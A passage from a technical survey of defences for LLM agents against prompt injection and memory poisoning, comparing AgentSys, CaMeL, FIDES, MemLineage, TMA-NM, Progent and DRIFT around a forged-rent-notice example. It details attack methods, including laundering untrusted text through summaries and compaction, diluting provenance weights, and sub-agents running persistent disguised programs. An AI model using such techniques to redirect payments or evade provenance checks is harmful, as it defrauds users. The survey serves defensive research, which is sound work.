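| Full AgentSys | 64.36% | 0.78% |

Isolation provides most of the security. The validator and sanitiser together stop some further attacks, but they mainly help the agent complete tasks that it would fail with isolation alone. Sanitising every output was the safest option, but it completed the fewest tasks because the sanitiser also deleted information the agent needed.

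An attacker who knows the design will target the worker's answer, because that is what reaches the main agent. Wen and colleagues tested one injection that tried to make the worker add an extra field to its answer, and separately had another model refine injections over repeated attempts. Overall attack success rose from 0.78% to 1.43% with the first method and 2.06% with the second. In banking it rose from 2.78% to 5.56% and 6.94% respectively, while in every other suite it stayed below 1%. The banking figures are the relevant ones for a finance agent, and they come from GPT-4o-mini alone.

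### CaMeL and FIDES

Two designs from 2025 go further by tracking where each value came from. Both use the Dual LLM pattern, which *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) traces to Willison in 2023. In this pattern, one model plans and another, which cannot act, reads untrusted text.

In CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, the planning model turns the user's request into a program before any tool runs. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes CaMeL as using a quarantined model that interprets tool outputs but can't change the program. If the program only lists bills, an email can't add a payment step. Each value carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it, and each tool has a policy that checks those records. A payment tool's policy can require the payee to come from a trusted source, but someone has to write a correct policy for every tool.

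*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that lets the planner choose its next step after each tool result. When part of a result is less trusted than the planner's context, the software stores that part in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool, have an isolated model answer a question about it, or open it. Opening it lowers the trust level of the planner's context. Ordinary code checks trust levels before any consequential call.

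FIDES can label each field of a result separately. With the banking tool, the planner can then see the date and amount of an incoming payment while the sender's free-text reference stays in a variable. A policy can also set separate rules for each argument of a tool call, for instance by requiring a trusted recipient for a message but allowing untrusted text in its body.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. After removing cases that the benchmark had misjudged, they counted 152 successful injections against a basic agent, 21 against FIDES with its policy checks off, and none with the checks on. Storing tool output in variables isn't enough on its own, because the planner can open a variable and follow injected instructions inside it. With the checks on, FIDES completed 52.5% of banking tasks and 59% of office tasks, compared with 98.8% and 75% for the basic agent.

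CaMeL stopped every attack but completed only 29.97% of tasks when Wen and colleagues reran it with GPT-4o-mini. *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026), a study of sub-agents, cites a completion rate of 67% for CaMeL on the same benchmark, so the result seems to depend heavily on the model or the set-up.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several agents, points out that untrusted data can still decide which branch of a program runs, even when the program is fixed in advance. CaMeL's interpreter can also miss the indirect flow that Denning described, leaving a variable marked as trusted when its value depends on an untrusted condition, particularly through a branch that did not run.

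### What happens to memory between sessions

In AgentSys, "memory" means the main agent's context window, and in FIDES it means the variables the planner holds during one conversation. None of these designs uses the word for notes an agent keeps from one month to the next. Louck observes that CaMeL and FIDES guard the path from prompt to action within a single session.

A later session that assumes its stored memory is clean therefore undoes the isolation, as a restart does under Biba's low-water-mark policy. In *The Misattribution Gap*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) passed poisoned documents through a shared store. FIDES lost its label between sessions in 101 of 110 cases, and the attack succeeded in all 101. *MemLineage* (2026) keeps the label by attaching it to the memory entry, and FIDES could run on top of such a store.

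Girrens and Wang designed SPA for this problem. In their example, a user asks an agent on Monday to keep the details of an invoice, and on Tuesday tells it to pay the invoice. SPA stores each result with a label and a description that the planner wrote before the tool ran. On Tuesday, the planner sees only the description, which is enough to plan a payment using the stored account number. Ordinary code then checks the whole plan against the labels before anything runs. If the account number is less trusted than a payment requires, the code rejects the plan. SPA doesn't let the planner try again, because it might keep adjusting an unsafe plan until it passed.

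To test SPA, Girrens and Wang split AgentDojo's 97 tasks into sequences of two to five requests and ran them with GPT-5.4-nano. Turning on the label checks lowered attack success from 0.3% to 0.2% and task completion from 62.5% to 35.3%. Most of the tasks that then failed were legitimate ones that needed outside data for an action, such as paying a genuine invoice.

The attack rates provide little evidence about delayed poisoning. In a comparison run, the researchers turned off the label checks and let the planner see the stored values, but attacks still succeeded only 0.6% of the time. They call the attack a weak test of this danger because its injected instructions seldom became part of a later plan. It is unclear how much SPA would help against an attacker who targeted the later session.

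### What still gets through

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that a text field can carry an instruction, such as one added after a person's name. They describe the worker's answers as schema-validated, but the final check tests only whether an answer is a valid JSON object, not whether it matches the declared fields. SPA checks every value against its declared schema. This check would block an extra field, but not an instruction inside a text field the main agent had requested.

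FIDES can rank answers by how much information their type lets them hold, from yes-or-no through a fixed list of options to free text. A yes-or-no answer has no room for an instruction, so a policy may let the planner rely on it. But the email's author can still determine the answer. For example, if the question is whether the landlord has changed banks, a forged notice produces a yes. Costa and colleagues left constrained answers out of the version they tested because most AgentDojo tasks did not need them.

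Some tasks require the agent to act on what a document says. In 43.8% of AgentDojo's banking tasks, the right actions depend on what the tools return. In many of these, the agent must read a file and follow its instructions, and FIDES blocks the resulting payment by design. AgentSys is less strict, since a worker may act on what it has read if the validator approves, but the decision then depends on a language model's judgement.

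In *CapLite* (2026), the planner commits to every action that changes something before any tool result arrives. A separate reader can then adapt its searches to what it finds. The user's request must state the recipient, account and amount of any payment. If the user only says "Pay the rent", the agent can't take the account number from injected text, but it can't take it from a genuine email from the landlord either. Injected text can still change what the agent looks up and what it tells the user.

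A narrow schema can also leave out useful information. If the main agent asks only for payees, amounts and due dates, the worker has nowhere to report that the landlord wrote about a new bank, so the agent can't answer when the user asks about it in April. The agent also loses the sender's address, which might have exposed the forgery. A free-text field for remarks would recover both, but it would also let an attacker pass instructions to the main agent. Wen and colleagues expect the choice to be hardest in exploratory work, where the main agent doesn't know beforehand what it is looking for.

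### What a worker inherits

An AgentSys worker starts with almost nothing from its parent. Some widely used agents restrict their sub-agents less. OpenClaw, for example, can create long-lived sub-agents that receive the parent's whole conversation, and by default it gives sub-agents every tool except those for managing sessions. If the finance agent worked this way, the sub-agent reading a stranger's email could also make bank transfers.

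In one test, Cai and colleagues gave OpenClaw's main agent a rule to read a certain file whenever a keyword appeared, then created a sub-agent whose only job was to tell jokes about history. When they sent the sub-agent the keyword, it read the file. In another test, a sub-agent created for an unrelated purpose ran a disguised program and set it to start at every login. The attacks also worked with models from five other vendors, which suggests that the fault lies in the surrounding software.

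Hermes and a third agent, Agent Zero, start each sub-agent from a prompt written for its role, so the sub-agent inherits less. Cai and colleagues regard this as a convention, not an enforced limit. They also point out that a sub-agent's memory can go out of date. If the parent finds and deletes a poisoned note, a sub-agent that already copied it keeps the copy.

To limit rights, Cai and colleagues propose a registry that records each sub-agent's tools and powers when its parent creates it. Ordinary code would check every call against the registry, and nobody could change the entry afterwards. The entry must fit the sub-agent's role, and no agent may grant a right it lacks:

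rights(child) ⊆ rights(role) ∩ rights(parent)

Both limits are needed. The finance agent can make payments, so the rule about parents alone would let it pass that right to the worker reading the inbox, but the worker's role does not allow payments.

For memory, they propose dividing the parent's memory into labelled segments. A sub-agent would receive only the segments that its role is cleared to read:

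memory(child) = {segment in memory(parent) : label(segment) ≤ clearance(role)}

Their example labels run from public to task-local to privileged, so they rank segments by secrecy. A poisoned segment marked public would still reach every sub-agent. The segment holding the rent notice therefore also needs a permission level based on its origin. A shared log would keep sub-agents from using out-of-date copies. The parent would record each segment it withdraws, and each sub-agent would check the log before using its copy.

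Surapani and colleagues note that sub-agents can also have their own memories and credentials. The registry would still check such a sub-agent's tool calls, but a filter on inherited memory would not cover what the sub-agent already had.

Cai and colleagues carried out the attacks, but they only propose the registry, the memory filter and the log. They explain how each defence would have blocked the corresponding attack but report no tests of the defences, and they leave the accuracy of the segment labels to future work.

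## Keeping the label when content is rewritten

The finance agent labels the landlord's notice in March, but the label helps in April only if it is still attached to the account number. Agents constantly rewrite their memory, such as when they summarise a session, merge two notes, turn a month's work into a skill, or pass text to a tool and save the reply. Each rewrite produces new text, and the system has to decide how to label it.

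Laundering is any rewriting or relaying that makes untrusted content appear to come from a trusted source. It doesn't require a clever attacker, since an ordinary summariser launders a claim whenever it drops the words "according to an email".

### Two ways to lose a label

Suppose the agent files the notice as an untrusted email. At the end of March it summarises its notes, and one line reads "Rent goes to the new account on the 1st". A system that labels entries by their writer gives this line the agent's own level. The email was the only evidence for the line, but the summary no longer mentions it.

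A trusted tool can have the same effect. Suppose the agent passes the notice to a document reader that extracts payment details from bills. The tool works correctly and returns the account number over an authenticated connection. A system that labels entries by the tool that returned them treats the number as trusted, although the tool only copied it from text written by a stranger.

In both cases the claim survives, but according to the survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), it loses the information that distinguishes outside data from a reported preference, a model's inference or an authorised policy. Checking the later wording can't recover that information.

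*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often summaries do this. Six open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters wrote memories from material that contained planted text. The prompt asked for helpful notes but not for sources. On cases adapted from AgentDojo, between 95.8% and 100% of the memories presented outside content as the user's history, an established workflow or a confirmation. Attacks can have a low success rate even when nearly all the memories are mislabelled in this way. With one of the models, only 8.3% of the attacks led to a harmful action in the later task, but 99.0% of the memories were mislabelled.

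Xu and colleagues prompted the models to write readable source notes into the memory text, but attacks succeeded about as often as before or more often, because the text still contained the planted action. They also asked a model to judge from the text whether a memory had a trustworthy source. A strict version blocked every legitimate action, and a permissive version let 98.4% of the attacks through. These results favour keeping the label outside the text, where ordinary code maintains it and the summariser can't change it.

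### What a signature proves

Cryptographic signatures are an obvious way to protect a label. Each party that may write to memory signs its entries with a private key, and the software drops any entry whose signature is invalid. Someone without a key then can't insert an entry directly or change the label on an existing one.

The March summary passes this check, however, because the agent wrote it and the agent's signature is valid. The signature proves who wrote the summary and that nobody has changed it since, but it doesn't show what the agent had read before writing it.

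*MemLineage*, published in May 2026, therefore adds a record of what each entry came from. The system has four parts that matter here:

- **Signed entries.** Each entry holds its text, its writer, a trust level and a list of its parents, which are the entries the model had in its context when it wrote the new one. The signature covers all of these fields.
- **An append-only log.** The log holds a digital fingerprint of every entry. Deleting an entry adds a marker with the reason and leaves the original fingerprint in place, so nobody can quietly rewrite the history.
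- **A weighted graph.** A link runs from each parent to the entry that followed from it. Its weight, between 0 and 1, estimates how strongly the parent influenced the new text.
- **A threshold.** An entry inherits distrust from a parent only if the weight of the link is above the threshold, written τ.

MemLineage numbers trust so that a higher number is less safe. Trusted entries have level 0 and outside content has level 3. The rule for a new entry is:

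distrust(entry) = the highest distrust(parent) among parents whose weight > τ

Suppose the March summary has two parents, the user's standing order at level 0 and the landlord's notice at level 3. If both links are above the threshold, the summary gets level 3. The agent can still recall it, but the system refuses a payment that relies on it. The same rule applies at every later step, so the low-trust label is passed to the end of any chain in which every link is above the threshold.

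The protection therefore depends on the weights. The simplest method gives weight 1 to everything in the context. It misses nothing that the software recorded, but it marks a note as untrusted even when the only untrusted content was an unrelated email that was open at the time. A more selective method asks a second language model to score each parent's influence. That model has to read the attacker's text to score it, so the attacker can include instructions to lower the score. MemLineage passes the text to the second model as quoted data and tells the model not to follow any instructions in it, which reduces the risk but does not remove it.

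### How many rewrites the distrust survives

If no parent is above the threshold, MemLineage treats the new entry as trusted. This default matters when an agent rewrites the same note many times. The designers modelled a judge that starts out confident and becomes less so with each rewrite. For rewrite number K, the weight of the link is:

weight = 0.9 × 0.7^(K−1)

Each weight describes the link between one version of the note and the next. The distrust carries through K rewrites only if the weight of every link up to K is above the threshold, and the last link always has the lowest weight.

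| Rewrite (K) | Weight | At threshold 0.30 | At threshold 0.10 | Published test at 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | Distrust kept | Distrust kept | Kept |
| 2 | 0.630 | Distrust kept | Distrust kept | Kept |
| 3 | 0.441 | Distrust kept | Distrust kept | Kept |
| 4 | 0.309 | Distrust kept | Distrust kept | No test |
| 5 | 0.216 | Distrust lost | Distrust kept | Lost |

The calculation matches the published test at every chain length tested, and in the test, the distrust label also survived five rewrites at a threshold of 0.10. A higher threshold gives weaker protection. At 0.50, the label survives one rewrite but is gone by the third, so a developer who measured only one rewrite would wrongly conclude that this setting is safe.

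If the finance agent rewrote its summary at the end of every month, the formula implies that the notice from March would lose its label at the end of July with a threshold of 0.30, or at the end of October with a threshold of 0.10. The account number would still be just as dangerous, and every later note based on the summary would start out trusted too.

A script supplied these weights, so the exact months mean little. Real judges may lose track sooner, later or not at all. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) provides the best evidence on how well software can trace rewritten text. Its system, NeuroTaint, compares the wording and meaning of a source with what the agent later sent to a tool. If it finds no match, it estimates whether the agent would still have made the call without the suspected source. On 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks, NeuroTaint found 93.5% of the flows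 from an untrusted source to a sensitive tool, and 92.1% of the flows it reported were real.

That is good enough to be useful for auditing logs after the agent has finished, which is what NeuroTaint is for. But because it misses about one flow in fifteen, relying on it to block payments would be risky in any system that treats an untraced note as trusted.

### How MemLineage performed

The main test of *MemLineage* used a scripted agent, three attacks and three set-ups. Each attack either always worked or never did:

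| Attack | No defence | Signatures only | MemLineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's entry, with no registered key | Succeeded | Blocked | Blocked |
| A poisoned record saved under the agent's own key | Succeeded | Succeeded | Blocked |
| Untrusted text that the agent summarised itself | Succeeded | Succeeded | Blocked |

The test clearly shows that signatures alone don't stop laundering. But every link had weight 1, so it didn't exercise the judge or the threshold. It showed that the system refuses the action when the link is present, which is close to checking that the code works as designed.

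Small tests on live models used a two-session task in which an agent summarised an outside document and then worked from the summary. Without a defence, GPT-5.3-Codex made the attacker's tool call in 5 of 20 trials and GPT-5.4-mini in 2 of 10. Under MemLineage the call never ran for either model, but with so few trials the true rate could be as high as 16% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 28% for GPT-5.4-mini. GPT-5.2 never attempted the call, so its trials provided no evidence about the defence.

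The designers also tested MemLineage on six pairs of banking tasks and attacks from AgentDojo. Only one of the six attacks succeeded against an undefended GPT-5.3-Codex. When they made the agent treat records in tool output as trusted instructions, all six succeeded. MemLineage stopped every attack in both versions of the test.

They then looked for ways to defeat their own system, and found three:

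- If the software fails to record the untrusted parent, the new note counts as trusted and the attack succeeds.
- An attacker can surround the planted text with trusted material so that its own weight falls. At a threshold of 0.30, an outside parent with weight 0.20 got through and one with weight 0.50 did not.
- Enough rewrites take the last link below the threshold, as in the table of weights.

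Stricter settings closed all three gaps. One blocks sensitive actions based on notes with no recorded parent, and the other counts any positive link to an untrusted parent. The first also blocked a legitimate instruction that the user had saved directly, because a direct instruction has no parent. A system that used the first setting would need to mark the user's own entries explicitly.

### TMA-NM's rule

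TMA-NM, Louck's scheme for ranking memory by origin, applies the minimum rule from Denning's work. Anything the agent or a tool produces gets the lowest level among its inputs, regardless of its content. The March summary has the notice among its inputs, so it gets the notice's level, which allows no consequential action. A summary of that summary gets the same level, and so does the hundredth in the chain. The restriction doesn't weaken with each rewrite because the rule uses no weights or estimates of influence.

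The monitor applies the same rule to each tool call without tracking data inside the tool, so the document reader's reply to the notice is untrusted too.

A tool that stores data can return untrusted content without its label, as an email reader can. If the agent enters the new account number in a bookkeeping app in March and asks for the landlord's details in April, the April request contains nothing untrusted. The app would have to store the labels with the data or be left off the list of trusted tools.

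Several other designs from 2026 use the same minimum rule. The system in *Causality Laundering* (2026) gives each tool call the lowest trust level of anything its data came from. The paper points out that this method is only as good as the labels assigned on entry. The memory system in *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) is stricter about tools and treats all their output as untrusted, even error messages. Summaries that its isolated reader writes from untrusted memory also stay untrusted.

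*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) reports a small simulation in which passing the label along stopped an attack. An attacker who could write only to a low-trust channel never changed the agent's stored belief, even with 50 false reports against four true ones. When a trusted tool read the same false reports and passed them on, the attack always succeeded. When the tool's output kept the label of its original source, the attack never succeeded. Singh assigned the correct labels by hand and did not track them in a real system, which Singh considers the hard part.

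### The three theorems

Louck calls a defence malleable if an attacker can raise an item's level by transforming it, without a trusted party's consent. Let D(x) be the level that a defence gives to item x, and t(x) the same item after any sequence of laundering steps. A defence is non-malleable if, for every item and every such sequence:

D(t(x)) ≤ D(x)

The laundering steps are summarising, echoing through a tool, and planting several copies of a claim so that they seem to confirm one another. The three theorems concern a small formal model of an agent that writes, retrieves and acts:

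1. **Content and derivation links are insufficient.** If the defence decides from an item's text, or from a link that rewriting can break, an untrusted item can cause a consequential action. The shortest example is to write the item, paraphrase it and act on it.
2. **Recording the origin is necessary.** If the system doesn't fix each item's origin when the agent writes it, the same failure is possible.
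3. **A fixed origin with restricted elevation is sufficient.** No untrusted item can cause a consequential action if its level rises only through two independent trusted parties or the user's fresh approval of that action.

A model checker, a program that explores every state a model can reach, verified these results for a memory with three slots, at most two sessions and a requirement of two independent parties. For the third theorem, it checked all 3,270 reachable states and found no violation.

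A real memory has far more than three slots. To extend the third theorem, Louck wrote down an invariant, a condition that should hold in every state, and had the checker start from every state in the small model that satisfies it. No single step broke the condition. The claim that this also holds for any number of slots and sessions rests on an argument by hand:

- Writing only fills an empty slot, so it can't change an item that has already caused an action.
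- Paraphrasing changes the text and the links, which the authorisation rule never reads.
- Elevation requires the independent trusted parties.
- Acting is possible only if the security condition already holds.

The argument is persuasive, but its last step shows that the third theorem is modest. The model permits an action only when the security condition is true, so it is unsurprising that no action violates the condition. The more useful finding is that rewriting content does not let an attacker bypass the rule. The model also assumes that origin labels are correct, and labelling is where a real system is most likely to go wrong.

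Jiang and colleagues have gone further with formal proof, using the proof checker Lean to verify the main guarantees of PerMIT's single-user core for runs of any length. They note that a proof about either system's model does not show that deployed software follows the model.

### The benchmark over eight models

Louck built a benchmark with 12 settings, such as payroll, travel and healthcare, and five kinds of consequential action, such as making a payment or sending data out. The main experiment compared five defences on eight models from six vendors, including GPT-5 chat, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

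| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundering attacks that succeeded | Corroborated legitimate actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Content scoring | 0% | 68% | 100% |
| Flow control within one session | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Lineage | 0% | 47% | 100% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Content scoring stopped every direct attack but made no difference to laundered ones. Flow control within one session made no difference to either kind, because it treats stored memory as clean. Around a third of the laundering attacks failed even without a defence, because the models didn't always follow the injected instructions.

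The laundering column averages three kinds of attack. Without a defence, summaries succeeded 74% of the time, tool echoes 68% and false corroboration 61%. Lineage blocked false corroboration, where the links to the untrusted items survive. Its average of 47% is consistent with it stopping none of the other attacks, since (74 + 68 + 0) / 3 is about 47. TMA-NM allowed none of 192 attempts of each kind, so the true success rate of each attack in these tests is below about 2%.

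To check whether the content scorer was simply badly tuned, Louck had a language model score memories from 0 to 100 for maliciousness and varied the score at which the system blocked an item. The test used three models, 81 attacks and 27 legitimate actions.

| Blocking threshold | Laundering attacks that succeeded, out of 81 | Legitimate actions allowed, out of 27 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none |
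| 5 | 3 | 9 |
| 20 | 15 | 23 |
| 50 | 18 | 24 |
| 75 | 21 | all |
| 100 | 45 | all |

No threshold did well at both stopping attacks and allowing legitimate actions. The only one that stopped every attack also blocked every legitimate action, and the lowest one that allowed every legitimate action let through a quarter of the attacks. The two are hard to separate because a laundered payee reads much like a genuine one.

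Lineage tracking has a setting for what to do when the record of derivation is inconclusive. In a test on three models, allowing the action by default let through 78% of summary attacks and 74% of tool echoes. Refusing by default stopped all the summary attacks but still let through 74% of the tool echoes, because the link to the trusted tool looked sound. It also blocked every legitimate action whose derivation was unclear.

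Louck's test without origin records showed that they account for all of TMA-NM's protection. Removing the tamper-evident log of decisions changed neither security nor usefulness, because the log exists for later audits.

Further tests checked whether the result held under more realistic conditions. In one, the open-source memory system Mem0 rewrote the agent's notes as it normally does. The attack succeeded in 50.0% of 96 episodes without a defence. It never succeeded with TMA-NM, because the monitor kept the labels in its own record, where Mem0 could not merge or reword them. Another test reproduced four attacks published by other researchers. These succeeded 38.2% of the time without a defence, 19.6% with lineage and never with TMA-NM.

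### How far to trust the comparison

Louck wrote the benchmark, the defence that won it, and the rules that stand in for the rival defences. The lineage rule falls back to trusting an item when no link to an untrusted source survives. The benchmark's laundering attacks break that link, so a defence with this rule is bound to fail. Using the rule is defensible, since MemLineage has this fallback and its designers acknowledge the weakness. But in MemLineage's own tests, the software recorded the link automatically and the summary attack failed.

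The stand-in for CaMeL and FIDES has a similar limitation in that it treats everything retrieved from memory as trusted. Jiang and colleagues point out that the stand-in's failures don't show that every deployment of those systems would fail.

The zeros for TMA-NM also depend on the test set-up, which gave the monitor the correct origin of every item. The benchmark shows that correct labels, passed along by the minimum rule, stop laundered text from triggering an action. It is much weaker evidence that a deployed system would have correct labels. The reproduced attacks strengthen the evidence a little because other people designed them, although Louck adapted them to the same test software.

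### Deciding what a note came from

The two schemes are more similar than their scores suggest. If MemLineage gives weight 1 to everything in the context, a summary gets the level of its least trusted parent, which is the minimum rule. They differ mainly when the record of a note's parents is incomplete. MemLineage treats the note as trusted by default, while TMA-NM assumes the monitor knows what the note came from.

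The monitor can record everything in the context window, but it often can't determine exactly which parts the model used. Louck acknowledges that identifying the value a model relied on would require tracking individual values, which TMA-NM doesn't yet fully do. One of the supporting experiments matched text instead, which an attacker could evade by disguising the value.

It is safer to distrust a memory by default when its record is incomplete. Xu and colleagues tested their own defence, which also uses the minimum rule, with damaged labels. With 20% of the source records missing, the system treated the affected memories as untrusted. No attack succeeded, but the share of legitimate actions that went through fell to 81.4%. False labels did more harm, as forging 10% of the confirmation records let 8.8% of attacks through.

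Even perfect tracking of where text came from can miss the kind of indirect influence that Denning described. *Selection Integrity for LLM Graph Memory* (2026) presents an attack of this kind on memories that store facts as a linked graph. The attacker adds a link that changes which records the system retrieves. The agent then reads only the user's own records, so checking each one reveals nothing wrong.

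Distrust can also spread too far, as Biba warned. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) treats this as an open research problem, because models often lose labels when they paraphrase, but distrusting everything they derive could block much of an agent's useful work. In Singh's simulation, accuracy fell from 100% to 54% on average when genuine corrections arrived through a low-trust channel.

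Xu and colleagues reduce the damage by applying the minimum rule to each claim in a memory separately, counting only the sources that support that claim. The software must match each claim to its sources correctly. Where the match is ambiguous, it keeps every candidate source and gives the claim the label of the least trusted one.

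## Keeping the user's own instructions distinct from summaries

A label on the landlord's notice limits what the finance agent may do in response to it. The agent also needs a reliable record of the user's requests, because those requests authorise payments. Some defences read the user's request, work out which tool calls it justifies and block all others. They rely on that text being the user's own, but compaction can replace it with a summary.

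### Deriving permissions from a request

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a system of this kind. Before the agent reads any outside content, a language model writes a policy based on the user's request and the list of available tools. Each rule in the policy names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments. If the user asks the agent to send the landlord the rent and gives the account number and amount, the policy might allow one payment tool, and only with that account and amount. Ordinary code then checks every tool call and blocks any that no rule allows.

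Some tasks need permissions that the request doesn't reveal. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list in an email, and only the email shows that the agent must post to Slack. Progent therefore lets the model propose a new policy after a tool result arrives. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, the system accepts a new policy P′ automatically only when:

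A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A solver, a program that settles logical questions, checks this condition for every possible argument. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval. An email that fools the model can therefore make it propose a new permission, but can't add one without approval.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, even with every policy expansion approved automatically. The first policy without updates cut the rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewer had few decisions to make. Progent doesn't cover attacks that only change the agent's answer or attacks that use permissions the task needs.

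*DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) derives an expected sequence of tool calls from the user's request, with a checklist of arguments for each call. If the agent departs from the sequence, DRIFT allows calls that only read data, but has a model judge whether any call that changes data or contacts someone fits the request. Another model searches tool results for instructions that conflict with the request, and DRIFT removes them before they reach the agent's context.

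Tests of DRIFT on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini show why its designers allowed departures from the plan:

| Version | Tasks completed, no attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.55% | 30.67% |
| Fixed plan | 43.22% | 2.14% |
| Plan with approved departures | 58.48% | 5.41% |
| Full DRIFT, which also removes instructions | 57.29% | 1.35% |

With a fixed plan, the agent failed about a third of the tasks it would otherwise have completed, mostly those that needed three or more calls. Allowing departures from the plan recovered most of those tasks but let more attacks through, because a language model decides which departures to allow. Progent relies less on the model's judgement because code detects every expansion of the agent's permissions, but someone still has to decide whether to approve each one.

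### How a summary takes the request's place

Progent and DRIFT read the request from a fixed position in the conversation, the latest user message. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) calls this position the request slot and examines what happens to it in long sessions.

Progent's own software derives one policy per session, which works badly when a session contains several requests. A policy written for "list my bills" won't allow the agent to pay one of them an hour later. Fei and colleagues ran 60 two-request sessions with no attack and no compaction. The agent completed the second task in 7 sessions (12%) when the policy was fixed at the first request, and in 41 (68%) when each request got a new policy. They therefore tested Progent with a new policy for each request. Progent's expansion check compares an update with the previous policy,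 so it doesn't protect a policy the model writes from scratch.

Compaction can bring outside text into memory, and where the software puts the resulting summary also matters. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, inserts it into the conversation as a user message, and so does OpenAI's Codex when it compacts locally. In all 1,108 automatic compactions that Fei and colleagues recorded (100 in Claude Code and 1,008 in Codex), the summary appeared where the user's request would go. The code of eight other agent programs and frameworks, including Gemini CLI and OpenHands, also inserts the summary as a user message.

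In one example, a user asks a banking agent how much they spent in March. One transaction contains an instruction to pay the attacker, and the agent tries to obey it. Progent blocks the payment because the user only asked a question. The session is then compacted into a summary that lists the blocked payment as unfinished work. When the user next asks the agent to continue, the model derives a new policy from the summary, and this policy allows exactly one payment, to the attacker.

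The summariser recorded what had happened, and the policy model granted what the text in the request slot seemed to call for. The mistake was to treat a model's summary of the conversation as the user's own words. To confirm that the summary's position was the cause, Fei and colleagues put the same summaries in different places. When the summary was in the request slot, 16 of 30 banking policies contained the attacker's account number. When it was presented as a tool result, none of 28 did, although all of those summaries included the number.

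Across 100 pairs of tasks and attacks, the attacker's action succeeded after compaction 31 times with Progent and 33 times with no defence. A small model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote the summaries and ran the agent in this test, so the results are weak evidence about newer models.

### Why leaving out the account number isn't enough

A summariser could simply drop account numbers that came from outside content. The policy model could then include the attacker's number only by guessing it. Fei and colleagues show that if a policy has at most ℓ characters and the number has h bits of randomness, the chance of a correct guess is at most:

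ℓ² × 2⁻ʰ

For a 2,000-character policy and 16 random digits, the bound is less than one in two billion. In the tests, 918 of 1,472 summaries left out the attacker's identifier, and none of the 918 resulting policies contained it, which agrees with the bound.

However, a policy can allow a payment to the attacker without containing the attacker's account. If the summary includes the user's wish to make a payment but omits the recipient, the model may write a rule that limits the amount but allows any recipient. For this reason, 78 of 410 banking policies would have allowed the attacker's transfer even though the summary had dropped the account. The researchers reran the agent under 80 stored policies with gaps like this. In 26 cases, the agent found the account again by rereading the poisoned item and completed the attacker's action.

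### When the user has already named the payee

The authoriser is most likely to succeed when the user has stated the correct account number. Fei and colleagues tested this with a version of the rent case. The user gives the landlord's account number and asks what a notice says. The notice comes from the attacker and contains a different account number as ordinary data, with no command. After the session compacts, the user asks the agent to pay this month's rent.

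Two newer models, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5, wrote the summaries using the compaction prompts from Claude Code and Codex. The researchers then had a model derive a policy from each summary and, for comparison, from the user's own messages.

| Model that wrote the policy | Derived from the summary: attacker's account allowed | Derived from the user's own words: attacker's account allowed |
|---|---|---|
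| GPT-4o | 290 of 320 (91%) | 0 of 80 |
| GPT-5.5 | 189 of 320 (59%) | 0 of 80 |

The summary recorded the account number from the notice next to the one the user had given, and the policy model couldn't reliably tell which was the user's. A stronger policy model helped but still allowed the attacker's account in more than half of the cases. Using only the latest message, "pay this month's rent", left the recipient open in every session, because the user had given the account number earlier.

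The researchers also let an agent running GPT-5.4-mini act under some of these policies. When the policy came from the summary, the agent paid the attacker's account in 33 of 80 episodes.

A notice can also influence the policy without compaction. Progent's update step reads tool results, and in 8 of 80 of these sessions it expanded the policy to include a payment to the notice's account before any compaction. The researchers applied these updates without asking for confirmation, but a user who reviewed expansions could have refused them.

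### What an authoriser can learn from text alone

Fei and colleagues prove a limit on how well any system, including a better summariser, can work out which account is suspicious if it sees only text, with no separate record of who wrote which part.

Suppose that one record in the text gives an account number. Let P_L be the probability distribution of everything the system reads when a legitimate source wrote that record, and P_A the distribution when an attacker wrote it. Let p_L and p_A be the probabilities that the resulting policy allows a payment to the account in each case. Then:

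p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap. The proof assumes that the system responds to a given text the same way whoever wrote it, so the system can treat genuine and forged records differently only to the extent that the texts differ.

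As a small example, suppose that notices differ only in whether their wording is plain or urgent:

| Wording | Genuine notices | Forged notices |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 80% | 60% |
| Urgent | 20% | 40% |

The distance is ½ × (|0.8 − 0.6| + |0.2 − 0.4|) = 0.2. A system that accepts only plain notices accepts 80% of genuine notices and 60% of forged ones, a gap of 20 percentage points. No rule based on this wording can achieve a larger gap. If the user needs the agent to accept 95% of genuine notices, it must also accept at least 90% of forged ones. A forger who copies the genuine mix of wording reduces the distance to zero, and the system then accepts forged and genuine notices equally often.

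The bound explains why models flag planted instructions much more often than planted data. The sender of a genuine rent notice has no reason to tell an AI agent to transfer money at once, so a summariser can flag this without rejecting many legitimate notices. But new account numbers appear in genuine notices too. In the rent test, the summaries flagged the attacker's account in all 159 cases where it came with an instruction and the summary kept it, but in only 30 of 319 cases where it was plain data. None of the policies that GPT-4o derived from the summaries with planted instructions allowed the attacker's account when the user asked to pay the rent.

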